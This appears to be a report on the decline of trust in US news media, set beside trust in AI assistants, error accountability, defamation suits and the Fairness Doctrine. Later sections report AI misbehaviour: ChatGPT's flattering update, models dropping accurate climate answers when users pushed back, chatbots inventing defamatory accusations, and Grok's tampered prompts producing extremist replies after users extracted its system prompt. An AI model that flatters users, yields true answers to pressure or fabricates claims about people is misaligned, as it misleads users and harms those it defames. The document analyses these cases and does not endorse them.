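Between 1976 and 1997, the media lost 19 points while the presidency and the courts gained a few. A general loss of confidence can't explain that. Between 2000 and 2024, however, the media lost 20 points and the three branches of government lost between 25 and 34. The later fall could therefore be mostly a general one, even though the earlier fall was not. (The media had less far to fall by 2000, and trust in the presidency depends heavily on who holds it.)

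Responses to a different Gallup question show the separation at about the same time. Gallup's *Five Key Insights Into Americans' Views of the News Media* reports that confidence in news organisations, the federal government and nine other institutions was similar in 1993. Confidence in the others then rose during the economic boom of the late 1990s and after the attacks of September 2001, but confidence in the news never returned to its 1993 level.

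### Politicians and rival outlets

Ladd's own explanation combines politics with competition. As the parties moved apart, each election mattered more, and party leaders gained from persuading supporters to ignore unwelcome reports. Cable television, talk radio and the internet then gave those supporters other sources of news. He also cites the end of the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule on how broadcasters treated controversial issues. Republicans adopted the strategy first and have pursued it hardest.

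President Nixon was an early example of a politician who attacked the press. Schudson recounts that Nixon told his staff to say "the media" instead of "the press" because it sounded manipulative and journalists hated it. But Gallup recorded its highest figure for trust in the press in 1976, two years after Nixon resigned, so attacks from the White House weren't enough by themselves to destroy that trust. This fits Ladd's view that politicians' criticism worked much better once their supporters had other sources of news.

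Trust in the press split along party lines around 2016. Between 2015 and 2017, as Donald Trump campaigned against the press and took office, the share of Republicans with no trust at all in the media rose by 21 points to 48%. By 2025 it was 62%, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). Democrats' trust rose from 51% in 2016 to as much as 76% in the following years, then fell back to 51% by 2025. A change in reporting methods is unlikely to explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions over the same two years. But coverage of Trump was very critical, so members of both parties may have been reacting to what they read as well as to what their leaders told them.

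Ladd also ran survey experiments, which avoid this problem because the researcher decides what each participant sees. Participants' opinions of the press were lowered by criticism from party leaders and by tabloid-style coverage, which competition tends to encourage.

New technology explains less of the early fall in trust. Facebook opened to the public in 2006, and Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, less than eight months before Gallup measured trust at 53%. Heterodox Academy's *Caught in the Nexus* notes that in every General Social Survey since 1988, fewer than 20% of Americans have expressed a great deal of confidence in the press. Early cable channels and talk radio could have contributed by 1988, but the web did not yet exist.

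Schudson suggests that people answering a poll sometimes act as cheerleaders for their party, so some of the partisan gap may not reflect trust. He draws on research about factual questions, where paying people for correct answers shrinks the gap between the parties. Questions about trust have no correct answer to pay for, so we don't know how much of the difference between 8% and 51% was sincere.

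### Reporting after Vietnam and Watergate

Journalism changed during these years. Schudson and Katherine Fink examined front pages of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Milwaukee Journal*. Conventional reports of who did what, when and where fell from 85% of the stories in 1955 to 47% in 2003, when about half were "contextual" stories that explained events. Reporters also asked presidents more aggressive questions after 1968, and coverage of candidates from both parties became more negative.

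Schudson thinks this made journalism better but may have made it less trusted, since people dislike reports that criticise their heroes. He doesn't regret any loss of trust, because he thinks the public of the early 1960s trusted institutions too much, including presidents who lied about spy planes and Vietnam. He also doubts that newspapers could regain more than perhaps "a tiny bit" of trust by explaining their methods. Benton Institute's *The Surprising Reason the Right Doesn’t Trust the News* summarises a related argument by the media scholar Matthew Pressman, that new beats such as race, sex and inequality distressed some readers, who then blamed the press.

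The idea that critical reporting lowered trust doesn't fit the dates well, since trust stood at 72% in 1976, just after the most famous piece of critical reporting in American history. It doesn't fit the evidence from other countries well either. Schudson shows that journalism also became more critical and interpretive in Sweden, the Netherlands and France. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, about half of Swedes and Dutch people said they trusted most news most of the time, compared with 30% of Americans and 29% of the French. Critical reporting can evidently coexist with fairly high trust. It may reduce trust more in a polarised country, where each exposé hurts one party and pleases the other.

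### Errors and bias

Trust in the press fell after the least partisan newspaper coverage on record. In Hirano and Snyder's counts of party phrases, the gap in how much Republican and Democratic papers wrote about their own parties closed in about 1980. The counts therefore don't support the simplest explanation for the fall, that people stopped trusting the press because it was biased. But they cannot detect a lean that all papers share.

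Surveys of American journalists give some reason to suspect such a lean. In those by Lars Willnat, David Weaver and Cleveland Wilhoit, the share who called themselves Republicans fell from 26% in 1971 to 3% in 2022. These figures don't measure what the journalists printed. For *There is no liberal media bias in which news stories political journalists choose to cover* (2020), Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles emailed newspaper journalists about a possible candidate for a state legislature and varied the candidate's politics at random. Journalists were about as willing to cover a conservative as a progressive, but the experiment did not test how they would have written the story.

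Two scandals offer a rough test of whether errors reduce trust in the press. In May 2003, *The New York Times* admitted that its reporter Jayson Blair had invented parts of many stories. Gallup's figure for trust in the media that September was 54%, the same as a year earlier. In September 2004, during the presidential campaign, CBS broadcast a report on President Bush's military service that relied on documents it could not authenticate. Gallup began interviewing five days after the broadcast and found that trust had dropped ten points. It had regained six a year later. Two cases prove little, and the campaign probably contributed to the drop, but Gallup recorded no decline after Blair's fabrications, which had no obvious partisan victim.

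### One broadcast, two biases

Even if coverage had been perfectly fair, many people would have called it biased. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) showed this using American television coverage of a 1982 massacre in Beirut. Lebanese militiamen had killed Palestinian and Lebanese civilians in an area under Israeli control, and the networks had discussed how far Israel was responsible.

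In the study, 144 Stanford students, some pro-Israeli, some pro-Arab and some neutral, watched the same news segments and rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in favour of Israel), with 5 as the midpoint. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each side thought the coverage favoured the other. Neutral students gave it an average of 3.8.

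Vallone and colleagues identified two mechanisms. The first is that people judge a report by different standards. Someone who is sure that one side is guilty will regard a report that gives both sides equal weight as a whitewash, even if he remembers it accurately. Balance can't satisfy him, because balance is what he objects to. The participant who told Stray and colleagues that school vouchers did not have two sides had a similar complaint. The second mechanism is that people perceive the report differently. The two groups reported different content, and each noticed more negative references to its own side.

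The effect helps explain how trust could fall without any change in the news. If more people become committed partisans, more people will see bias in the same broadcast. Conversation may strengthen the effect. Eveland and Shah (2003) found in a national survey that people who talked about politics mostly with like-minded people perceived more bias, especially if they were Republicans.

But the effect alone would have turned both parties against the press. For most of the past twenty-five years, only Republicans lost trust in it. Democrats also became more partisan, yet they trusted the press more in 2018 than in 2000. Something else must explain the difference, such as attacks by Republican leaders or a real lean in the coverage.

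The experiment also has a limit as a defence of journalists. Complaints from both sides don't prove that journalists are doing their job, though journalists often say they do. Biased coverage would draw complaints from both too if partisans on the favoured side wanted it to favour them even more.

### Impartial news in other countries

People still say they want impartial news. In the Reuters Institute's 2020 international survey, 60% preferred news with no particular point of view, and 28% preferred news that shared theirs. A year later, 74% of those asked wanted outlets to present a range of views and let people decide, and 66% wanted outlets to try to be neutral on every issue.

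These answers may not predict what people will watch or believe. Ladd argues that sober, nonpartisan news has a limited audience when other kinds are available. Even if the Stanford students had all asked for impartial coverage of Beirut, each group would have wanted a different broadcast.

Public broadcasters, many of which have a formal duty of impartiality and depend less on advertising, are among the most trusted news sources in much of northern and western Europe. But the institute found that trust in BBC News among British people fell from 75% in 2018 to 55% in 2022, a period that included the bitter last stages of the dispute over leaving the European Union. The BBC's duty of impartiality, which did not change in those years, may have helped it keep more trust than its rivals, but it didn't prevent the decline.

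### Trust in AI assistants

The companies that build assistants start with little goodwill. In June 2026, 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, according to Gallup (2026). The figure was 17% for newspapers and 14% for television news.

Surveys about AI assistants are recent and use many different questions. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Felix Simon, Rasmus Nielsen and Richard Fletcher surveyed people in six countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. They found 29% trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Google's Gemini. Among people who had recently seen AI-written answers at the top of a search page, half said they trusted them. A Pew survey from the same year found that only 9% of Americans got news from chatbots at least sometimes. About half of this group said they at least sometimes saw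 news there that they thought was inaccurate.

Trust in assistants seems to be correlated with use. ChatGPT was both the most used and the most trusted assistant in the six countries. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 31% of Americans trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 46% of those who used AI. One survey can't show whether using an assistant builds trust or people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

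The link between trust and accuracy looks weaker. In a 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in about three-quarters of its answers, yet it was the second most trusted assistant in the Reuters Institute's survey. Most users never check answers as those journalists did, and errors they don't find can't affect their trust much.

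Perceived neutrality does not predict the ranking either. Readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral, yet more people trusted ChatGPT than Gemini. The surveys covered different people and asked different questions, and far more people know ChatGPT, but a strong effect of neutrality on trust should still have shown up at least faintly. Neutrality may matter more within a single model, since telling models to be neutral made Republicans modestly more interested in using them.

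Available polls do not show a partisan divide over AI assistants like the one over the press. In 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But that question covers far more than chatbots, and people who share a concern about jobs can still disagree about whether ChatGPT is fair.

Assistants may also benefit from an assumption that machines have no politics. In *The Str(AI)ght Scoop* (2021), Joshua Cloudy, Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman gave partisans news attributed either to a human journalist or to an AI. The AI label made readers think of machine-like objectivity, so they perceived less bias. The study appeared before ChatGPT and before politicians began to accuse assistants of bias. The advantage it found depends on readers believing that machines are objective, and they could stop believing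 this even if the assistants' answers stayed the same.

### How much credit neutrality deserves

The best evidence that neutrality helped newspapers is how Republicans and Democrats answered the 1956 survey. Most newspaper owners supported Republicans on their editorial pages, and the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson had complained of a "one-party press". Republicans accordingly thought better of newspapers, and 78% called them fair, but so did 64% of Democrats. A Democrat in 1884 would have had little reason to call a Republican paper fair. Keeping the owner's politics out of the news columns probably helped many Democrats trust papers whose editorials they disliked.

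Low polarisation and weak competition may have contributed as much to trust in the press as objective reporting did. Democrats in 1956 seldom heard their leaders call the whole press an enemy, and most had few other sources of news. These conditions all held at once, so the survey can't show how much each contributed to trust.

The later record shows more clearly that a newsroom could keep its rule of neutrality and still lose the trust of most of one party. Most large American newspapers still professed objectivity in 2025, when 8% of Republicans trusted the media. They may not always have followed it, and trust might have fallen further if they had abandoned it. Balanced AI answers received high approval from both sides in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, which is encouraging, but no politician had told the participants beforehand whose side the author was on.

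## Who answers for errors and bias

In April 2003, Macarena Hernandez of the *San Antonio Express-News* read a front-page *New York Times* story by Jayson Blair about the mother of a soldier missing in Iraq, and recognised passages from her own story. Her editor complained to the *Times*, and *The Washington Post* reported the complaint. Blair resigned within days, and the *Times* printed four pages about his work after finding problems in 36 of 73 recent articles. Its two top editors resigned in June. By the end of the year, the paper had its first public editor, an in-house critic with a column.

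This case shows most of the ways an impersonal newspaper can be made to answer for its errors. Hernandez had two printed texts to compare and a named reporter to accuse, a rival paper wanted the story, and editors could lose their jobs. Even so, catching Blair took months. In an earlier story, he had described the family home of Jessica Lynch, a captured soldier, as overlooking tobacco fields and cattle pastures, though it overlooked neither. Her family joked about the mistake but never called the paper.

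### Corrections and names

The *Times* gave its corrections a regular place only in 1972. To find out how often papers correct their errors, Scott Maier sent stories from ten American dailies to people who appeared in them. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), he reports that they found factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked. The papers had corrected 23 of these, or less than 2%. Some of the errors were surely minor, and people are not neutral judges of stories about themselves, but the rate is still low.

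AI assistants have no corrections page. Before the November 2026 midterms, the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, put voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the study, says that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th District that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. NPR's story misstated where one of the people it quoted worked, and NPR corrected it. A voter who got the wrong deadline from Claude and reopened the conversation a week later would probably find the same wrong date.

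Developers that store conversations could, in principle, search them for an error and write to the users affected. Newspapers could never do this because they do not know which readers saw an error. However, many users might dislike having their conversations searched more than they dislike the error.

A federal law of 1912 also required newspapers that used the cheap postal rate to publish the names of their editors and owners. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that print tied a paper's voice to identifiable people because it fixed editorial choices in time and form. Anthropic names the main writers of Claude's constitution, but they did not see the Michigan answer before it went out. Readers can blame an editor for a bad story he failed to read, because reading it was his job. Nobody at Anthropic has the job of reading Claude's answers before users do.

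### Critics without power

The press resisted outside judges. In 1947 a commission of scholars and public figures under Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, published *A Free and Responsible Press*. It warned that an accurate report can still mislead, as newspapers showed three years later in their coverage of Senator McCarthy's lists. It also asked newspapers to criticise one another, and proposed an agency, independent of both government and the press, to report every year on the press's performance, but nobody created one. The *Chicago Tribune* said the commission wanted a free press "Hitler style", and backed a book-length rebuttal. Other editors complained that no working journalist had sat on the commission. Even Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*, who had paid for most of the work, disliked the result.

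The National News Council, a private body set up in 1973, investigated complaints against national news organisations and published its findings, but it could not fine anyone or order a correction. The *Times* refused to cooperate from the start, and few papers gave the findings much space. The council closed in 1984. Schudson (2013) points out in *Reluctant Stewards* that journalists also have no equivalent of the bar associations and medical societies that can remove a member for unethical conduct.

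Ombudsmen did better because they worked inside the newspaper. The Louisville *Courier-Journal* appointed the first in America in 1967. A public editor at the *Times* could question reporters and publish an opinion of their answers in the paper. In 2004 the first of them, Daniel Okrent, asked in a headline whether the *Times* was a liberal newspaper, and replied in his opening line, "Of course it is." He was thinking mainly of social issues such as gay marriage. But the publisher could abolish the post, and did so in 2017, arguing that readers on social media had become a stronger watchdog. Those readers could complain publicly, but they didn't have the public editor's access to reporters.

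None of the large AI developers has announced a position like Okrent's. The closest equivalent may be Meta's Oversight Board, which published the study of protest flyers but has no authority over the other companies whose models it tested.

Rival papers were the easiest check on a newspaper, as the Blair case shows, though by the 1980s only a few dozen American cities still had competing dailies. AI companies compete fiercely and publish unflattering scores for one another's models, as Anthropic did with its test of even-handedness. But OpenAI's competitors can't read the answers ChatGPT gives its users the way Hernandez could read the *Times*.

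### Millions of private answers

Every copy of a newspaper edition has the same words, and anyone can keep one and show it to a lawyer. An assistant writes a new answer each time, usually for one person. Researchers at Washington State University asked ChatGPT each of their questions ten times. In SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times*, the lead author says that the answers switched between true and false, with five of each for several questions.

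Newer evidence is more favourable to assistants. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old rules as current, and in a handful of cases their answers were plainly inconsistent. The ODI, a British research institute, also reported high levels of inconsistency in answers about public services.

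In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate change when users pushed back, according to International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). An audit that asked each question only once would have missed these errors.

Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong voting deadline in one answer out of a hundred. A tester who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the error, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If a million voters ask, about 10,000 will get the wrong date. With a newspaper, checking one copy is enough to find a misprint that appears in every copy.

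The model may also change before anyone finishes testing it. After Full Fact (2026) published a separate test in August, Google replied that the charity had used outdated models. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily avoid testing outdated models because they can't tell which version the public is using.

Harm from an assistant's answers is difficult to prove. A man who suspects that an assistant is telling employers he is a criminal can't look up what it told them, as he could with a newspaper's back issues. If he asks the assistant himself, he may get a different answer. If he does get the damaging one, the company can suggest that his wording produced it. Slant is even harder to prove, because one lopsided answer could be an accident and people can't see the answers others receive.

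### Outside audits

Outsiders can at least question an assistant as often as they like. The largest audit of assistants' news answers so far, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found significant problems in 45% of them. Public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and the researchers did not select them for difficulty. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

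| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of all answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raises the overall rate considerably, since the other three assistants average about 34%. In one answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

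The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for audiences and use their work, so they had a reason to be strict. They also told the assistants to use each broadcaster's own material where possible, which probably created sourcing errors that an ordinary question would not. But they lifted the technical blocks that normally keep assistants off some of their sites, which should have helped the assistants. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier round to 37%.

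The EBU argues that all news organisations occasionally make such errors but have robust processes to identify and correct them. Maier's 23 corrections make the claim about robust processes hard to accept for newspapers. The EBU's point about blame is stronger. In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A broadcaster can therefore lose trust over an error it didn't make. An EBU executive complains in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences".

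The EBU's members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The closest thing to a repeat was Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, for which researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC news for two weeks in February 2026 and put them to six chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash came first, with 95.6% correct. Gemini had evidently improved, but its trouble in 2025 was mostly with sources, which multiple-choice questions do not test. The chatbots did worse in Hindi, averaging 79.3% correct on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, compared with about 90% for each of the other five language services.

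Audits can also show that assistants do better than search engines. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

An audit measures what an assistant usually does, but a few words of instruction can quickly change its behavior. Elon Musk's company xAI showed this with its assistant, Grok, in 2025.

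In February, users got Grok to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI and made the change without asking. The company removed the instruction.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X about unrelated subjects, including baseball. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

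In early July, readers could see from the published prompts that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. The company deleted posts, removed that line from the prompt and later apologised, but it attributed the replies to old code whose instructions had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The fault had been active for 16 hours. *The New York Times* later tested Grok on 41 political questions under successive versions of the published prompt, and found that by 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third.

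xAI responded fast and disclosed a good deal by the standards of the Blair case. But it did not name the person behind the May change, and outsiders had no way to check its explanations. The discovery was partly luck, because Grok replies in public on X. Thousands of people saw the same strange answers in May and July and compared them. If the same edit had been made to an assistant that people use in private, each user might have thought the strange answers were an isolated oddity.

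User complaints can still lead a company to correct its assistant. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days after users posted examples of it flattering them absurdly. The company later admitted that some of its own testers had felt something was off before the launch, but its measurements had looked good. Users can recognise flattery on sight, but they are unlikely to notice a slight slant in an answer about the minimum wage, so they have no reason to post it.

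### Defamation without an author

Libel law lets a wronged person sue rather than just complain, though American courts have limited that right. In 1960, supporters of Martin Luther King bought an advertisement in *The New York Times* that accused the police in Montgomery, Alabama, of mistreating protesters. It contained small errors, such as saying that the police had arrested King seven times when they had arrested him four times. The advertisement did not name L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, but he sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

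The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It ruled that a public official could win only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Articles in the paper's own files contradicted the advertisement, but that didn't prove actual malice, because the people responsible for printing it had to have known or been reckless themselves. Courts later extended the rule to public figures. The rule let newspapers report on powerful people without fearing ruin over an honest mistake, but it also means that libel law corrects few such mistakes. Libel law does not correct slant at all, since nobody can sue over one-sided coverage of an issue like the tariff.

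This rule fits an assistant badly, because no one has a state of mind about a sentence before the model writes it. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, as accused of embezzlement. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, and produced the false story only after further questions. Riehl confirmed within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it.

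Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) gives three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice, and that he could not establish damages. He had conceded that he suffered no actual harm (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The court also refused to hold OpenAI liable merely for running a system that can make errors, which it said would be strict liability.

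That outcome seems right on the facts, since one sceptical reader saw the claim and rejected it. The reasoning about warnings is more troubling. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the judge's point that Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. Yet OpenAI defends its neutral default by arguing that people need to trust ChatGPT to learn from it. A newspaper that asked for its readers' trust would probably not escape a libel suit by printing a warning under its name that some stories might be invented.

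Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further when he sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, and Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that he became a consultant to the company on political bias and invented facts. The remedy is odd because Starbuck had complained about a false statement, but the settlement gave one side's campaigner a role in deciding what counts as slant.

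He then sued Google over statements by Bard, Gemini's predecessor, including false accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge would not dismiss that theory before the two sides exchanged evidence. The theory is weak because chatbots can be wrong about their own behavior, as Claude was about its reasons for refusing protest flyers. But the exchange of evidence could give outsiders a rare look at how a developer trained and instructed a model.

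James Keene's lawsuit against Google tests whether a company is liable for false AI statements that continue after a warning. Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the answers at the top of its search results, described him as serving a life sentence and attributed this to a Wikipedia article that did not say so. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his further claim that the false statements continued until at least late that month, long after he had told the company. If he proves this, Google will find it harder to argue that nobody there knew. But the statements he complains of kept changing, first mentioning a life sentence, then the murders of three women, then a particular prison in North Carolina, so Google could perhaps have fixed one version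 and still published the next.

None of these American cases has ended in a court award against a developer. Germany has no equivalent of the Sullivan rule. A court there has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### Public rules and private answers

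Developers can reply that they disclose far more about their rules than newspapers did. The Canons of Journalism were brief, and the editor whom Tuchman questioned could not explain what made a story an analysis. OpenAI publishes a long specification with worked examples and a record of revisions. It calls the document a transparency and accountability tool that helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". This is an improvement, because a user who gets a lopsided answer about immigration can point to the rule it breaks, which a newspaper reader in 1970 could not do for a story that felt unfair.

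One saved conversation can show an outsider that a model broke a rule, and with a large sample outsiders can estimate how often it does. The usual objection, that no outsider can confirm that a company follows its specification, is therefore too strong as stated. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible. It reports that its models' compliance has improved over time, though it acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules.

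A breach can be hard to interpret, though. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so the company may tell a critic who finds a violation that training has not caught up yet. The Spec also covers only the model, but other parts of the product, such as memory, can affect an answer.

The objection is strongest against a company's promises about its own conduct. OpenAI pledges not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. Someone reading a sample of answers might suspect that OpenAI had broken either promise, but could not confirm that it had kept them. Someone independent would need to see the instructions and training records to do that. Full Fact cites the head of Microsoft AI as saying there is now broad agreement that outside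 auditors should have access to companies' systems, though he was speaking about safety in general.

Newspapers could keep their rules vague because their output was public. Hirano and Snyder could count Republican rallies in the papers of 1880 because libraries had kept the pages. A historian who wants to know what assistants told Michigan voters in October 2026 will have only the Dewey Square Group's sample, some screenshots, and whatever the companies choose to release.

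## What happens when governments require neutrality

Critics and auditors can embarrass a company that breaks a promise to be neutral, but a government can fine it or shut it down. The First Amendment prevents officials from telling editors what to print, so American newspapers have rarely faced this threat, but radio and television stations faced it for almost forty years.

### The Fairness Doctrine

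In the United States, a station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use a frequency, and the FCC grants licences to applicants who will serve the public interest. In 1941 the FCC ruled that a station must not promote its owner's opinions. In 1949 it replaced this rule with what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. Stations could take sides, but they had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard.

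The duty to air opposing views was looser than people tend to remember. A separate law gave rival candidates equal time, but when covering issues, a station did not have to give each side equal time or balance any single programme. It could broadcast a talk against raising the minimum wage on Monday and let a union official of its choice answer on Thursday. The FCC almost never enforced the duty to cover controversial issues in the first place. One exception came in 1976, when it told a West Virginia radio station to cover strip mining, which the station had ignored.

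The FCC relied on complaints instead of monitoring broadcasts. A listener had to name the station, the issue, the date and the time, and give reasons to believe that the station had neglected the other side in its programming as a whole. This was hard because few people listen to one station all day. The FCC then considered only whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. According to its 1974 report on the doctrine, the FCC received about 2,400 complaints in the 1973 financial year and sent 94 of them to stations for a reply. A station that lost a case usually had to give the other side some airtime. But in 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a Pennsylvania station controlled by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire, because the station had neglected opposing views and misled the FCC about its plans.

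The doctrine could also make broadcasting more accurate. In 1967, after a lawyer named John Banzhaf complained about cigarette advertisements on a New York television station, the FCC ruled that stations running such advertisements must also tell viewers about the risks of smoking. Stations then broadcast antismoking messages free of charge. Balance helped here because the evidence favoured the side that viewers had not been hearing.

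### A right of reply on the air but not in print

In November 1964, a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book against Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. The Fairness Doctrine required stations to let people reply to personal attacks. Cook asked for free airtime, the station wanted him to pay, and the FCC sided with Cook.

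The Supreme Court upheld the FCC without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, and that two stations on the same frequency drown each other out. The government therefore has to choose who may broadcast, and it can require those it chooses to share the frequency with people it turned away. The Court called the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount".

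Newspapers won the opposite result five years later. Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union, was running for the Florida legislature when the *Miami Herald* printed editorials against him. A 1913 Florida law entitled candidates to a free reply in any newspaper that attacked them. Its supporters argued that readers needed this right because most cities had only one newspaper left. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court set out this argument at length and then unanimously struck down the law. It reasoned that replies take up space and money, so editors might avoid controversy to avoid having to print them. Even if a reply cost nothing, the Court held, the law would still take away editors' power to decide what to print.

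Both points apply to broadcasters as well, yet the Court did not mention *Red Lion* in *Tornillo*. The scarcity argument was also becoming odd, since many towns with a single daily newspaper had several radio stations. An AI assistant uses no broadcast frequency and needs no licence, so *Tornillo* looks like the closer precedent. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but this scarcity resembles that of a one-newspaper town, which the Court did not accept as a reason to overrule editors.

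### Complaints as a weapon

Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that the Democratic National Committee had supported Cook's work and organised fairness complaints against conservative stations. Bill Ruder, who had served in President Kennedy's Commerce Department, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found such programmes too expensive.

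Republicans used the doctrine too. In 1970 CBS gave the Democrats 25 minutes to answer President Nixon, who had often spoken on television. The Republican National Committee complained, and the FCC ordered CBS to give the Republicans time to respond to the Democrats. An appeals court overturned the order the next year.

A complaint could hurt a station that had done nothing wrong. After KREM, a television station in Spokane, Washington, supported a local bond issue for a world's fair, it spent about $20,000 on legal fees and 480 hours of staff time defeating a fairness doctrine complaint. A small station that read about this case had a good reason to play more music and discuss fewer public issues. Officials could therefore discourage criticism without winning a case, so the low number of rulings against stations is a poor measure of the doctrine's effect.

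### Radio after 1987

In June 1987, President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the fairness doctrine into law. He argued that "bureaucratic regulation" could not avert the dangers of a timid or biased press (quoted in Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*). The FCC repealed the doctrine that August.

In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa treated the doctrine's repeal as a natural experiment. If the doctrine had made stations avoid controversy, its end should have led to more news and talk. They counted radio stations by format from 1975 to 1995. The share of AM stations with an informational format, such as news or talk, rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995.

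One objection is that AM stations had to find something new anyway, because music sounds better on FM and listeners had been moving there for years. Hazlett and Sosa looked at FM stations, which did not have this problem, and found that informational formats had grown there too, though from a low base. This answers part of the objection. But satellite distribution had also made national talk shows cheap, and Rush Limbaugh's began in 1988, so the timing could be due as much to one very successful programme as to the FCC.

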